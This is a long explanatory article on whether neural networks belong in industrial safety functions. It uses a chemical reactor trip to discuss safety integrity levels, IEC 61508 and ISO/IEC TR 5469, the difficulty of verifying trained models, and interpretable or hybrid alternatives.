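# Neural networks in safety-critical industrial automation: opacity, causal models and learning after installation

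## Safety functions, neural networks and the three objections

Industrial automation is the use of control equipment to run machines and process plants with little human intervention. Most of this equipment is used for production. A smaller part is there to prevent injury, fire or the escape of dangerous material, and engineers design and approve it under much stricter rules. Neural networks, the computing method behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), have many uses in production but very few in protection. The same is true on railways. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), neural networks help predict when track circuits and point machines will need repair, but railways do not use AI to detect obstacles on the rails, where an error could kill someone.

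Critics of neural networks in protective roles raise three objections. The first is that nobody can read how a trained network gets from its inputs to its output. The second is that the network has no explicit model of cause and effect. The third is that it normally stops changing when training ends, while the plant around it keeps changing. These are different faults, and fixing one can leave the others in place, though they are easily lumped together as one complaint about "black boxes".

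### Control and protection

The example used throughout is a chemical reactor, a stirred steel vessel in which two liquids react at about 100 °C and give off heat. Cold water runs through a jacket around the vessel. Heat speeds up the reaction, and a faster reaction gives off more heat, so if the cooling falls short, the temperature can keep rising until the vessel bursts. A neural network handles routine control. Every second, it takes in the temperature, pressure and flows and sets the coolant valve. The reactor also has a high-temperature trip. A second thermometer feeds a small, separate controller, which shuts the reactant inlet valve when the reading passes 130 °C.

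Process engineers call the part that runs the plant day to day the basic process control system and the trip a safety instrumented system. *Functional safety*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that designers normally build control systems for flexible operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents, even though failures of these systems often lead to accidents.

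Shutting the feed at 130 °C is a safety function, an action that a system must perform to prevent or reduce harm. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed. A thicker vessel wall also makes the plant safer, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to act. A safety function of this kind needs a sensor, a logic solver that determines when to act, and a final element such as a valve, all of which must work. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508. An IEC (2022) overview of the standard gives an example that an engineer can test a valve against: valve "Y" should open in two seconds when the pressure in vessel "X" rises to 2.6 bar.

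The trip has its own thermometer. If it shared one with the neural controller and that thermometer stuck at 95 °C, the controller would cut back the cooling and the reactor would heat up, but the trip would not detect the rise. HSE guidance on control systems therefore recommends protection that is sufficiently independent of control, including in its power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures.

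### Setting a safety integrity level

How reliable does the trip have to be? The answer starts from a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, how often and how badly, at first without counting any protection. They then settle what frequency is tolerable. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, sets out the arithmetic. If F_np is the frequency of the hazardous event with no protection and F_t the tolerable frequency, the protection may fail on at most this share of the occasions that call for it:

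PFD = F_t / F_np

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand, and its inverse is the risk reduction factor. Most plants have several layers of protection. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the basic formula of layers of protection analysis for these plants, in which the frequency of the hazardous event equals the frequency of the initiating fault multiplied by the failure probability of each layer. This is valid only if the layers are independent of one another and of the initiating fault.

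Suppose the reactor's cooling control fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm with its own thermometer then alerts an operator, who fails to act one time in ten, HSE's typical figure for a well-designed system. Suppose also that the company will tolerate a runaway once in 20,000 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × PFD must not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the trip may fail on no more than one demand in 200.

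That number determines the trip's safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The instrument maker PR electronics publishes the limits in a reference chart for engineers, and the risk reduction factors are calculated from them. Each level's range includes its lower failure limit but not its upper one.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
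|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor trip needs SIL 2. It is measured by its probability of failure on demand because it acts rarely. The usual dividing line is one demand a year. The hourly figures apply to functions that act more often or continuously, such as a control loop that must hold a temperature below a safe limit. Brown notes that continuous safety functions are rare in process plants. Instead of calculating the SIL, some companies read it from a risk graph, a chart based on rough grades of consequence, exposure, avoidability and likelihood.

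The calculation also shows that the neural controller affects safety even though it is not part of the trip. If the controller lost control of the temperature once a year instead of once every ten years, the trip would have to fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, and SIL 2 equipment would no longer be enough. HSE guidance lets designers claim no better than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or about one in eleven years, for an ordinary control system unless they treat it as safety-related too.

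These targets are severe by machine learning standards. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (2023) that 10⁻⁹ failures per hour means one failure in roughly 114,000 years, whereas 99% accuracy counts as excellent in general AI work. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. A controller that made one decision a second with 99% accuracy would make 36 errors an hour. Most of those errors might be harmless, but the gap would still be many orders of magnitude.

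### Random and systematic failures

Equipment fails dangerously in two ways. A random hardware failure comes from physical decay, such as when a relay burns out or a valve seizes. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will fail, but records from many valves give a failure rate, and adding a duplicate valve or testing more often makes a dangerous failure less likely. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, manufacture, operation or maintenance. It happens again whenever the conditions that expose the mistake return, until someone corrects the mistake. A duplicate does not help, because it contains the same mistake.

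Software does not wear out. The computer running it can, but a fault in the program is always systematic, and so is a fault in a neural network. If the reactor's network misjudges a certain combination of high pressure and low flow, the network and every copy of it will make the same error each time that combination occurs.

Mistakes of this sort are common. The IEC overview cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced the primary cause to specification in 44% of cases, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. Nearly two thirds of the primary causes therefore arose before the system entered service. Changes made after commissioning caused another 20%, which is directly relevant to a network that keeps changing. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but specification was clearly the most common primary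 cause.

No table of failure rates exists for mistakes, so standards address them through the methods engineers use. Brown explains that a higher SIL also requires more demanding methods for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. For software, these include reviews, tests, and tracing each requirement through the design to the code. All of them depend on a written requirement and a design that a reviewer can compare with it.

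### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple bend, for instance by replacing any negative value with zero. For a whole layer this is

h = max(0, Wx + b)

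where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the constants and h the list of outputs, which become the inputs of the next layer. A plausible controller for the reactor might take eight measurements, pass them through two layers of 64 units and put out one valve position. Counting the constants, it would have 4,801 adjustable numbers.

Training sets them. They start at random values. The training program feeds in an example, measures the error of the output as a single number L, the loss, and works out how L would change if each weight w rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

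w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. After many thousands of such steps, the errors on the examples are small, and engineers test the network on examples they held back from training. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), separates training by the kind of data. In supervised learning, the examples come with right answers, such as the valve positions that good operators chose. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for groupings in the data without answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score instead of right answers. The IET also warns that a system trained only on normal operation may lack the behaviour it needs in abnormal conditions. This is a problem for the reactor, whose records will contain thousands of ordinary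 days and perhaps no runaway.

A frozen network, whose weights do not change after installation, produces the same outputs from the same inputs, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues state. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) nevertheless lists "non-deterministic output" among the typical challenges of AI. These statements can both be true, because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can yield different networks. Some designs also draw random numbers while they operate, though an ordinary frozen network does not. Such a network can still give the same wrong output every time, and there is little to check its behaviour against.

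For the trip, somebody wrote down the rule "shut the feed valve above 130 °C", somebody else turned it into a program, and a reviewer can compare the two. For the network, training examples replace the written rule. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. A network still has requirements, such as "keep the reactor between 90 and 110 °C", and IET holds that requirements at this level should be the same whatever the technology. But everything a software reviewer would normally read between that requirement and the 4,801 numbers is missing.

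### The three objections

The objection from opacity is that engineers cannot follow or review how the network gets from its input to its output. Anyone can print the weights, but no single weight represents anything an engineer would recognise, such as a heat of reaction or a safe margin.

The causal objection is that a network trained on plant records captures which values tend to occur together but contains no equations for what determines each variable. A structural causal model consists of such equations, which can be used to compute the effect of an action. Without them, the network may mislead when someone takes an action that the records do not show.

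The objection from freezing is that a frozen network cannot adapt to drift, a change over time in the plant or its data that makes earlier training data unrepresentative. Drift can occur, for example, when scale builds up in the cooling jacket, the plant starts using a new catalyst, or a sensor ages.

A model can avoid one of these faults and still have another. Suppose a program searches the reactor's records and produces a short list of rules, including "if coolant flow is above 40 litres a minute, the reactor is hot." Anyone can read this rule, and it is true in the records because the controller opens the coolant valve when the reactor heats up. But an operator who took it for a causal rule and closed the valve to cool the reactor would cause a runaway. In causal notation, the rule describes P(hot | high flow), the probability that the reactor is hot when the flow is observed to be high.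 The operator needs P(hot | do(high flow)), the probability that it is hot when someone sets the flow high and changes nothing else.

Now take the heat balance that a chemical engineer would write:

C · dT/dt = Q − U · A · (T − T_c)

The reactor temperature T rises with the heat Q from the reaction and falls with the heat that passes into coolant at temperature T_c. C is the heat capacity of the contents, A is the area of the jacket wall, and U measures how easily heat crosses it. The equation is readable, and it is causal because it predicts the effect of colder water before anyone has tried it. But if the engineers measured U on the first day and entered it as a constant, the equation cannot learn. Once scale on the jacket wall has halved the true value of U, the model predicts twice the cooling that the jacket delivers. Engineers could also replace Q with a neural network trained on laboratory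 data. The model would still be causal, but part of it would be opaque.

Neural networks can learn while in use, though the objection from freezing is often overstated as the claim that they cannot. The training step shown above works just as well on live data, and changing the weights while the system runs is called online learning. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues devote a section to learning at runtime and list work on neural networks there from as early as 2001. A related term, continual learning, means learning from a sequence of data or tasks, online or in batches, without losing what was learned before. This last condition is included because new training can erase old skills, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

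The difficulty with online learning is assuring the result. The IET considers such learning inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards wherever it can affect safety, because any change requires an impact assessment and fresh verification before the system returns to service. A network that adjusts itself every second could never complete that process. Engineers freeze networks so that the version in service is the one they tested. They can still retrain a network offline, test it again and install the new version at the next shutdown.

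### Three uses of a network

How much this matters depends on what the network does in the plant. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety reissued in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), distinguishes three uses, and the reactor can illustrate each.

A network could replace the safety function's fixed limit of 130 °C and use many readings at once to decide whether to shut the feed. It might detect a runaway earlier than a single thermometer can. But if it missed one, the reactor's last automatic protection would have failed, so all three objections apply fully here.

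The neural controller described above is a different case because a conventional safety function guards the equipment it runs. An error by the controller may spoil a batch or trigger a safety trip, but it causes an accident only if the other layers also fail. A conventional safety function can also back up networks that only advise people. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design in which AI predictions of how leaking hydrogen will spread help operators understand the situation, while an independent emergency shutdown system with a conventional logic solver performs the safety function.

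The remaining use is as a tool for designing safety functions, in which case the network may never interact with the running plant. Myklebust and colleagues suggest, for example, an assistant that supplies material from past hazard analyses and helps to identify conflicting assumptions in a new one. Engineers can take days to review its suggestions, whereas a trip must act within seconds. But if they accept a bad suggestion, such as a trip limit set ten degrees too high, it becomes a systematic fault in an otherwise conventional system, which will then trip at the wrong temperature.

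## The case for keeping neural networks out of safety functions

Because software faults are systematic, safety engineers base their trust in a program on how people developed it rather than on a measured failure rate. Khlaaf calls this approach by its usual name, "production excellence". Many of its methods compare one document with the next, such as a requirement with a design, the design with the code, or the code with a test. The case against neural networks in safety functions is that training removes the design and the code from this sequence.

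### From requirement to code

*Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text by Lundteigen, follows one requirement through software development: "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure." In the architecture, a safety input module takes the pressure reading, one named controller runs the shutdown logic and an output module sends the valve command. The detailed design gives the tag numbers of the pressure transmitter and the valve, with the rack, card and channel for each. After coding, testers check the modules, then the assembled system, then whether it meets the original requirement. By comparing the requirements with the code, a reviewer can find faults before the plant starts, such as an unimplemented requirement or code that nothing in the requirements calls for.

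If a neural network performed a safety trip, no particular weight would correspond to the requirement "shut the feed before a runaway". CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, describes this gap in its railway software standard, EN 50716, published as *Railway Applications* (2023). According to the standard's 2026 draft amendment, building the model and the training algorithm is conventional software engineering, and developers must follow the standard for that work. But they do not break the requirements down into components, and their training data probably omit some possible inputs, so they cannot easily show how much their tests have covered.

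Lundteigen picks out four properties in IEC 61508 that are hard to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Simplicity matters more in safety functions than in most software. A safety trip does one thing, so two people can read all of its logic in an afternoon and agree that it is right. A neural network might perform well in its place, but it would be harder to check.

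An alternative is to run the network and count its failures. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, accepts that such statistical evaluation could work in theory but notes that it is controversial for safety software. It is also slow. Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida, which suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications before a device's field record is sufficient. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours. An upgrade can invalidate the record, and retraining a network presumably would too.

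### Five problems in checking a trained model

Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued, lists five problems with verification and validation. Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation confirms that it does its intended job.

A trained model has no prior specification, only training data and a loss function. The reactor's records might include several occasions when the stirrer stopped, but they contain no requirement that a reviewer could trace and a tester could check, such as "if the stirrer stops, shut the feed within five seconds".

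Engineers also cannot separate a neural network's behaviour into parts. In a conventional system, they give each hazard its own countermeasure and keep the countermeasures from interfering with each other, so they can test each one alone. In a neural network, the responses to a stopped stirrer and to a high temperature depend on the same weights. Adding training examples of stopped stirrers may improve the response to that hazard but worsen the response to high temperature, so engineers would have to test both again.

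Neural networks are also hard to test thoroughly. Testers of ordinary software draw some tests from the problem and others from the structure of the code, which roughly matches the structure of the problem. IEC 61508 includes measures of how many of a program's statements and branches the tests have exercised. Neural networks typically have no branching statements, so a single test could run nearly every line of the reactor controller's code and reveal almost nothing about its behaviour. Testers could instead divide each of the controller's eight measurements into ten bands and test all 100 million combinations. A computer could do this in minutes for so small a network, but somebody would have to know the right answer for each combination, and the network could still go wrong between the tested points.

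The fourth problem is unpredictability. Engineers cannot tell in advance how the model will respond to an unfamiliar state, and in some models a little sensor noise can change the output by more than a negligible amount. TR 5469 does not use "unpredictability" to mean randomness.

The last argument is drift, which takes two forms. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for example because a replacement sensor has a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a machine starts to run faster and people need to stand further away from it. Retraining can correct for either, but each update to safety software takes a lot of work. Drift is the weakest of the five arguments for exclusion, because a conventional trip can also go out of date. A new catalyst, for example, might make a limit of 130 °C too high. But the engineers who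 chose that limit should have recorded why, so whoever changes the catalyst can check whether the reason still holds.

TR 5469 also suggests remedies, such as checking that the data include examples of every hazardous situation in the hazard analysis. For a reactor that has never had a runaway, those examples would have to come from a simulator.

### What the standards permit

IEC 61508's entry on AI is narrower than the ban it is reputed to contain. Line 5 of the software architecture table in Part 3 reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard rates this technique as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, but developers may still use it if they justify it. Even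 so, Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes the standard as practically forbidding AI in many critical infrastructures.

The reactor trip needs SIL 2, so the advice is against a neural version. Its developer might reply that recognising a runaway is not "fault correction", so line 5 does not apply. That would not help much, because the developer would still have to show that the network has the four properties Lundteigen picks out. In practice, these general demands keep networks out more than the line about AI does. Part 7 of the same standard is even mildly encouraging about AI. Analog Devices quotes a statement from it that AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels, meaning parallel parts of a system that work by different methods.

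EN 50716 has a broader entry, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which carries no recommendation either way at basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1. CENELEC explains that standards for verifying AI are still too immature for it to relax the provisions, so its draft amendment contains no new technical requirements. The draft clarifies that the table of techniques covers the architecture of software that runs on the railway and does not apply directly to support tools. It also lists four challenges that nobody can yet be confident of solving: complete and accurate training data, verification of the trained software, validation of what it has learned, and "adversarial attacks and missing causality". The last puts the causal objection into a standard for working engineers. Comments on the draft closed on 26 June 2026, and publication is due in April 2027.

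Railways show how strict the requirements for safety functions are. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the Copenhagen Metro's interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is a SIL 4 function, and even door control is SIL 3. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) finds no standardised way to certify a deep-learning model for railway use.

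The general standards are changing slowly. Lundteigen's text, which cites a 2026 guideline, still calls the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 current. The standard's entry on AI is under review for a later edition. TR 5469 is only informative, and a joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is turning it into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope is still limited to the same three uses of AI. IET gave 2026 as the planned publication date. Serbia's standards institute lists Part 3, the worked examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Myklebust and colleagues note that the chip maker NVIDIA provided the convenor for TR 5469 and one of the two convenors for IEC 61508, so a company that profits from wider use of AI has helped lead the work on both.

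### The classes and usage levels of TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies AI by where it is used in the system and how well engineers can check it, rather than making a single decision on whether to allow it. It defines six usage levels for where the AI is used. The reactor examples below illustrate its definitions.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A network that decides when to shut the feed |
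| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for early signs of a sticking trip valve |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can then decide automatically | A tool that writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Helps to develop the safety system, with no automatic decision by the resulting function | A tool that helps to design a diagnostic display |
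| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The neural controller of the coolant valve |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network on an isolated computer that forecasts product quality |

The second question sorts technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology fully under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula whose coefficients an engineer has chosen would normally qualify. Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate for the shortfall. For Class III, no adequate methods are known.

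At Levels A1 to C, existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs an additional "appropriate set of requirements", and for Class III the report offers no acceptable route. At Level D, existing standards are enough for every class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level where the table allows a model to learn while it runs.

The neural controller belongs at Level C because an unreliable controller would change how often the safety system has to act, which is the report's example of an indirect effect. Having a conventional trip is therefore not enough to move the controller to Level D. At Level C, it must be Class I or II, and its weights must stay frozen. The requirement for frozen weights comes from the report's table. The body of the report calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses a system at Levels A to C that changes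 its own behaviour.

A safety trip performed by a neural network would be Level A1. Its class is harder to determine because no type of model has a fixed class. The software libraries a network runs on can be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III. TR 5469 gives the example of a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A network performs part of the robot's safety function by turning its camera images into a map of distances. Conventional software checks the map and stops the motor if something is too close. TR 5469 puts the network in Class II because developers can find methods for achieving each property that matters, including robustness and the ability to work in a new warehouse.

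So the scheme does not support a complete ban, but it is far from an approval. The robot example lists kinds of evidence, such as test plans and performance measures for each image, but gives no pass thresholds, and the classification table does not include SIL. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the additional methods for the same neural trip are good enough, and that judgement determines whether the trip is Class II or Class III.

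### Which software techniques carry over

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 line by line. It formally covers the parts of an AI system that meet existing standards, but its comments also show where a trained model does not fit those standards.

Techniques that treat the software as a black box apply to neural networks almost unchanged. They include functional tests, tests at the boundaries of the input range, process simulation, performance tests and fault-tree analysis. The same is true of configuration management, which records the version of every component, and of analyzing what a proposed change could affect. Engineers can also still guarantee a maximum response time, since a frozen network can do the same amount of arithmetic every time.

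Techniques that depend on reading the software are mostly limited to the code around the model. Coding standards and restricted programming languages work for the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the model. Static analysis, which looks for errors in a program without running it, reveals less in a model than in ordinary code. Formal proof is possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole application. Limits on module size need a new measure, such as the number of weights or connections, because an assessor can learn little about a network from its lines of code.

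Tracing safety requirements into the model's specification is also sometimes difficult. The annex gives the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian, which would have to cover people the developers might not think of, such as someone in a wheelchair. As a partial solution, it describes existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which break the task into measurable parts, such as the accuracy of a given number of pixels, regardless of the software that produces the result.

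The annex calls stateless design, in which a program keeps no memory from one calculation to the next, "not appropriate" for AI. That looks wrong for the networks in this reactor, since a frozen network of the simple layered kind is already stateless. The broader pattern in the annex is more persuasive and favours exclusion, because the methods unavailable for a neural network are largely the ones that let a reviewer find a design mistake by reading, before any test exposes it.

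### Feedback

Ladkin objects that TR 5469 misdescribes some of the systems it is meant to cover. In the account that Ladkin quotes, an AI system has a "model", which holds knowledge, and an "algorithm", which queries the model and produces an output such as a prediction. The algorithm is conventional software that engineers can check under IEC 61508. Ladkin compares this with adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as conditions change, and which NASA has tested with neural networks in flight. The controller's commands to actuators change the state that the sensors measure next. The controller also contains the neural network, so, unlike the algorithm, it is not conventional software. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not address the safety of adaptive controllers.

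Part of this is a matter of wording. The published report pairs a model with its "parameters" instead of an algorithm with a model. The reactor controller fits that description well enough, since its 4,801 weights are the parameters and the arithmetic that applies them is the model. Ladkin also concedes that a prediction is only one example of an output.

Ladkin's objection about feedback still holds. TR 5469 describes an AI system in three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from them and producing outputs. A note to its diagram states that feedback loops are missing, which is a serious gap for the reactor. If the network opens the coolant valve slightly too far, the vessel cools, and the network's next input is a temperature that its own error produced. A controller can be nearly right on every recorded example and still make the temperature swing more and more widely once it controls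 the valve. The objection therefore does not support using networks in safety functions, because it means that TR 5469, the main guide to admitting them, is incomplete for the controllers that most plants would want.

### What exclusion gives up

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* blames conservative standards for holding back AI that could, for example, cut carbon emissions from coal-fired power stations. This objection is about production, so it has little force against a rule that applies only to safety functions. Under such a rule, a network can still tune a boiler while conventional equipment protects it.

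IET makes a better argument, that AI may detect serious threats no earlier system could, and that where a wrong decision would do little harm, this benefit may well outweigh an occasional mistake. AI may also decide more reliably than people in some tasks. IET does not extend this argument to high-consequence uses, where engineers already know how to reach a tolerable risk with conventional digital equipment.

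The reactor is one of those uses. A thermometer and a fixed limit already provide the trip, and a network that detects runaways earlier could be added to it instead of replacing it. TR 5469 places AI at Level C if it clearly provides extra risk reduction and its failure is not critical to the accepted level of risk. Such a network could be allowed to shut the feed valve but never to hold it open, and the trip at 130 °C would still have to reach SIL 2 without it. The plant would then keep its existing protection if the network missed a runaway, though it would lose a batch to a false alarm.

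When the task is to recognise a person, there may be no conventional sensor to fall back on. A light beam across a doorway detects that something has broken it but cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet. CENELEC observes that machine learning is valuable where truth tables and Boolean logic cannot fully express the requirement. Networks are therefore most useful where the chain from requirement to code is hardest to build. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI inside a process plant's safety function only "in rare cases", and add steps for data preparation, training and monitoring that existing functional safety standards do not cover.

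The traditional answer is to change the workplace. IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design ahead of protective devices, and a fence can keep people away from a robot without recognising anyone. But a fence rules out work in which people and robots share a floor. If the alternative there is no automatic protection, even an imperfect network might prevent injuries. If tests showed that the network missed one person in fifty, its probability of failure on demand would fall within SIL 1, the only level at which IEC 61508's entry on AI is neutral. However, the misses would be systematic, so the robot could stop for nearly everyone but never for a person in a wheelchair.

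## The case for models that engineers can read

Some models that learn from data are easier to check than neural networks. If training produced five short rules instead of 4,801 weights, a reviewer could compare each rule with the hazard analysis, and a programmer could copy the rules into the reactor's trip as ordinary code. Such a model is interpretable, meaning a person can read and check its structure directly. Some researchers want interpretable models to replace opaque ones wherever a mistake could do serious harm. But a readable rule can still be dangerous to follow, as the one about high coolant flow is, so there is also a case for causal models.

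### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known version of the argument. She criticizes post-hoc explanations, which use a second method to account for an opaque model's output after the fact. Usually that method is a simpler model that reproduces most of the original's outputs. If it reproduced all of them, the original would be unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its user does not know which. In Rudin's example, it is wrong in one case out of ten.

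Even a higher percentage of agreement would not be enough in a plant. A short rule list that matched the reactor's network in 99.9% of the recorded seconds would still disagree with it for about 86 seconds a day, and those could be the seconds when the temperature is rising fastest.

An explanation can predict every output of a model and still be wrong about why the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only variables correlated with race in the data, such as age and criminal history. At the reactor, coolant flow and temperature rise together, so an explanation could attribute an output to the flow when the network responds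 only to the temperature.

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as temperatures and pressures, although many people assume it must be. Rudin's closest example to industry is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them, which is easier with a readable model.

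Rudin also offers a conjecture about why accurate, readable models should be common. Many different models fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and if this group, the "Rashomon set", is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. More data should shrink the group, but a plant has a great deal of data on ordinary days and almost none on runaways. A hundred models might therefore match the reactor's records equally well and still produce different responses to a runaway. Test scores cannot show which response is right. An engineer who knows the reaction might be able to tell, but only if the models are readable.

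Rudin suggests two rules for regulators. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. This would fit easily into functional safety, where developers already have to justify any technique that IEC 61508 does not recommend.

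### Fraunhofer IPA's criteria

A German research institute for manufacturing and automation takes a softer line. In Fraunhofer IPA's *Making AI ready for safety-critical applications* (2021), a press release for the institute's white paper *Dependable AI*, the researcher Xinyang Wu says that models whose decisions people cannot trace are not directly suited to safety-critical uses "unless the model has been certified by the correct method". The institute proposes five criteria:

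- People must be able to explain every decision that the algorithm makes.
- Engineers must check the algorithm before use by formal verification, a mathematical proof about its outputs.
- Where such a proof is impractical, they must test the algorithm statistically on large amounts of data or many units.
- They must measure the uncertainty behind a neural network's decisions.
- They must monitor the system in operation and record its inputs and outputs.

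Only the first of these directly favours readable models. The fourth mentions neural networks, so the institute evidently expects some to pass. Wu also accepts an explanation given after an error if it helps prevent a repeat, but Rudin would object that such an explanation may be false.

The exception for certified models had little practical meaning in 2021 because, as Wu noted, no norms or standardised tests existed to certify them against. TR 5469 has since described kinds of evidence, but it sets no pass marks. Fraunhofer IPA now sells help with the problem from €20,000. The services listed on its web page, *Dependable AI*, include explanation methods, more robust training and estimates of uncertainty. These improve or examine a model rather than replace it with a readable one.

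### Rules, curves and formulas

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies gives the answer. A rule list for the reactor might be: if the temperature is above 115 °C and rising by more than 2 °C a minute, shut the feed; otherwise, if the stirrer has stopped, shut the feed; otherwise, leave it open. A decision tree is similar, but the answer to each question determines which question comes next.

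The difficulty is to find a list that is both short and accurate. Rudin describes the task as choosing the model with the lowest value of

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add one condition at a time and can end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, finds the true minimum by proving that most lists cannot be the best without trying them. On arrest records from Broward County in Florida, it found three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences in less than a minute. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

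A trip would need a different formula, one that counts a missed runaway as far worse than a false alarm. If one record in a thousand comes just before a runaway, a list with no rules, which never shuts the feed, misclassifies only 0.1% of the records. With λ at 0.01, no rule could reduce the error enough to be worth adding.

Engineers can check all of a short decision tree. A tree with 20 end points divides every possible combination of readings into 20 boxes and gives one answer in each. A reviewer can look at every box that extends above 130 °C and confirm that the answer is to shut the feed. Few researchers had applied this to safety systems when *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems* (Wang and Chung, 2022) reviewed 92 papers. Only three were about decision trees or collections of them, all on formal verification. Bayesian networks, which link variables in a diagram and attach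 probabilities to each link, had a much longer history in reliability analysis.

If engineers approve the tree and program it into the logic solver themselves, the installed trip contains no trained model. Training would then be a development tool, at Level B1 of TR 5469, and assessors could presumably review the trip as conventional software. Engineers cannot convert the 4,801 weights in this way.

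Some relationships are too smooth for rules. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

y = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Engineers can plot every curve, so they would know something was wrong if the temperature curve showed the risk of a runaway falling above 120 °C. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the result depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. The reactor has at least one such combination, because a stopped stirrer matters little when the vessel is cool but a great deal when it is hot and coolant flow is weak.

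Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. It tries combinations of mathematical operations, keeps the short ones that fit well, and varies them to produce new candidates. From reactor data, it might find that the heat released by a reaction grows exponentially with temperature, which a chemist could compare with the known rate law.

### Physics with a learned part

Engineers can write the reactor's heat balance before anyone collects data, and this equation provides much of a readable model. The hard part is Q, the heat from the reaction, which depends on the temperature, the concentrations and the state of the catalyst. A hybrid model keeps the equation and uses a small neural network for Q alone. During training, a program starts from a recorded state, calculates the temperature over small time steps and compares it with the recorded temperature. It then adjusts the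 network's weights to reduce the difference.

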